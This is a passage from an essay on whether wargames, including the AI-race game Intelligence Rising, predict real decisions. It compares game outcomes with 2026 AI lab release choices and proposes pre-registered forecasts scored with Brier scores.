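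Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In one game, the players doubted that nuclear weapons would have any real role in a limited conflict and also feared escalation, but Pauly coded only the fear. Many scenarios are described in just a few words, such as "Poland crisis", so readers can't tell whether they would have tempted anyone to use nuclear weapons.

The officials' restraint matches the historical record, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weak evidence that the games predict real decisions, because simply forecasting "no use" every year would also have been right. Pauly's more informative finding is that officials were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Reddie and Goldblum found little difference between experts and others in SIGNAL, but they defined experts much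 more loosely. Pauly's comparison isn't randomised, and the two sets of games may have differed in other ways, but it is still a reason to worry about AI games in which students play chief executives.

*Politically unthinkable* (2024) offers a different explanation for the gap between games and reality. It examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenarios should include the political obstacles that leaders face in real crises. In a launch game, the equivalent would be the staff, regulators and customers who punish a reckless launch, and the investors who punish a delay.

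### Real releases in 2026

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed a top-level system over imminent safety concerns, though the rules gave them little reason to. Labs have since made some real choices that people might compare with this finding.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The concern seems to have had some basis. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

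This decision is evidence against the broad claim that a lab in a race never holds anything back, but it is much weaker evidence against the finding from the games. Anthropic said it worried about what people might do with the model, whereas the teams in Intelligence Rising had to worry that the system itself was unsafe. Mythos Preview was also not the last step in a race, so a rival's launch the following month would not have ended the race.

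Most importantly, Anthropic restricted its model rather than delaying it. A lab that restricts a release can still earn money, learn from customers and show that it is ahead, whereas a lab that delays benefits from the model only through internal use in the meantime. In the earlier deploy-or-hold calculation, both labs' systems were safe with probability 0.6, so deploying was worth 0.36, and holding was worth nothing to a team that cared only about winning. If a restricted release is safe with probability 0.9 and brings 70 per cent of the benefits of a full one, it is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.38. Even a purely selfish team that would never agree to wait would therefore choose it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising asked the deploying team whether it wanted to delay, so their finding can't show how often teams would have restricted a release.

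On 9 June, Anthropic made a model of the same class available to everyone. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The public had waited about two months for such a model, and the company had given a safety reason for the wait. If the finding extends to general releases, this is modest evidence against it. But nobody outside the company knows whether it would have kept waiting if the safeguards had failed or a rival had launched first, which are the conditions the players faced.

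*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

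These reports describe doubts among staff rather than company decisions, so they don't yet show whether the companies will act like the players in Intelligence Rising, who also talked a great deal about safety and then deployed. If the companies launch these models with the doubts unresolved, they will have done what the players did. If one of them holds a finished model back for many months on safety grounds while a rival is close behind, that will be the clearest counterexample so far. A delay forced by employees would also reveal something the game left out, because the players had no staff who could leak, resign or refuse to work.

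Researchers can't tell from three well-publicised events how often labs delay launches. Outsiders rarely hear about a launch that slipped by three weeks because of a bad test result, or about one that went ahead over a safety team's objections. For a fair comparison, researchers would need a list of every model a lab finished training, with the doubts raised about each and what the lab then did.

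### Whether playing changes later decisions

Game results transfer when people decide in real life as they did in the game, and a game has influence when playing it changes their real decisions. The SIGMA games seem to have had a fair amount of transfer and little influence.

The games did affect some players. Schneider and Ganz report that John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air strikes that a recent wargame had shown to be ineffective. But LeMay, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor, dismissed the games as useless or biased. Walt Rostow, who had ordered the 1964 study and read its results, became a leading supporter of a bigger war. Ball had been sceptical about Vietnam for years,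 so the game may mainly have given him another argument.

A game can also convince players without changing their decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the strategist Thomas Schelling's games had been. His remark is evidence that the games felt like a real crisis to someone who was in one, but it doesn't show that they improved his advice.

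Some sponsors use games to confirm what they already think. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise, the opposing commander sank much of the invading fleet with missiles and speedboats carrying explosives. The organisers refloated the ships, restricted the opponent's moves and had the American side win. The Harvard Political Review argues that this gave officials false confidence before the Iraq war. In 2015, a review by the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, found no direct link between what the Pentagon learned from wargames and what it then did in its programmes.

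The evidence from AI games is more limited. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that running it changed their views. For example, they became more worried that a state losing the race would attack the leader. They left players' evaluations of the game to a separate study. Four of their games were for AI companies, but nobody appears to have published what those players later did at work. Even a before-and-after questionnaire would measure only beliefs, and a player who becomes more worried about AI may still approve the next launch on schedule.

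Organisers could measure a game's influence on real decisions by inviting 60 officials or lab managers and drawing lots to decide who plays now and who plays in six months. Before the second group plays, the organisers could check what each person in both groups had done, such as scheduling a drill for withdrawing a model or asking for an outside test. Because colleagues talk to each other, it would be better to assign whole departments or agencies by lot, though that requires many more people. RAND could take a simpler approach with its own exercises and count how many of the plans that players asked for exist a year later.

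### Recording predictions and scoring them

Testing whether game results match real decisions requires a written prediction that nobody can change later. Before play, the organisers should choose a real decision that is still open and write a question about it with a date and a fixed set of answers. For a lab's next model, they could ask who will be able to use it 90 days after training ends: anyone, selected organisations, only the lab's staff, or nobody. They should also decide which documents will settle the answer, and whether a release with heavy safeguards counts as available to anyone.

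As a baseline, a group of people similar to the players should read the same briefing before the first run and give their own probabilities without playing. If the players' forecasts are no more accurate than this group's, the game has not improved the forecast.

The organisers also need to decide in advance how to turn runs into probabilities. One simple rule is to add one to the count for each possible outcome, so that an outcome no group reached doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and in ten runs the lab ends up with a general release seven times, a restricted release twice, internal use once and the fourth outcome never. Adding one to each count brings the total to 14, so the probability of a general release is 8/14, or 57 per cent.

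Once the real decision is known, a Brier score measures how close a forecast came to it. The score is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others). A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The readers' forecast below is invented.

| Forecast | Anyone | Selected organisations | Staff only | Nobody | Score if anyone can use it | Score if only selected organisations can |
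|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of the game | 57% | 21% | 14% | 7% | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| People who only read the briefing | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Equal odds | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the lab opts for a general release, the game's prediction is more accurate than the readers'. If it restricts the model, as Anthropic did in April, the game's prediction is less accurate than equal odds. Either way, one decision is weak evidence. If games were right 62 per cent of the time and readers 31 per cent, as in Green's experiments, researchers would need about 40 decisions to detect the difference reliably. Labs launch models often enough to make that feasible, but many launches are routine and researchers would learn little from them.

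Some outcomes will not fit any of the answer options. In Green's study, five people rated how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. In three of the eight conflicts, most of the raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. Organisers can use such ratings alongside the Brier score, provided the raters don't know which forecast came from the game.

The reasons for a decision need scoring too, because a game can predict the decision correctly by accident. The organisers could predict whether the lab's main reason will be safety, money, law or a rival's move, and have two coders compare that prediction with any emails, testimony or company statements that later become public. Those records may take years to come out, as they did with the SIGMA games.

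An outside body should hold the forecast until the real decision is made, and the people who will make that decision should neither play the game nor see the forecast. Otherwise a lab might change its plans because of the game, and nobody could tell whether the game had predicted the decision or influenced it. The organisers should also commit in advance to a list of decisions to forecast, such as those about every major model from three named labs over the next two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo have already publicly graded the technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, including the ones that were wrong. A fixed list would hold games to the same standard, because nobody could quietly drop the decisions that a game got wrong.
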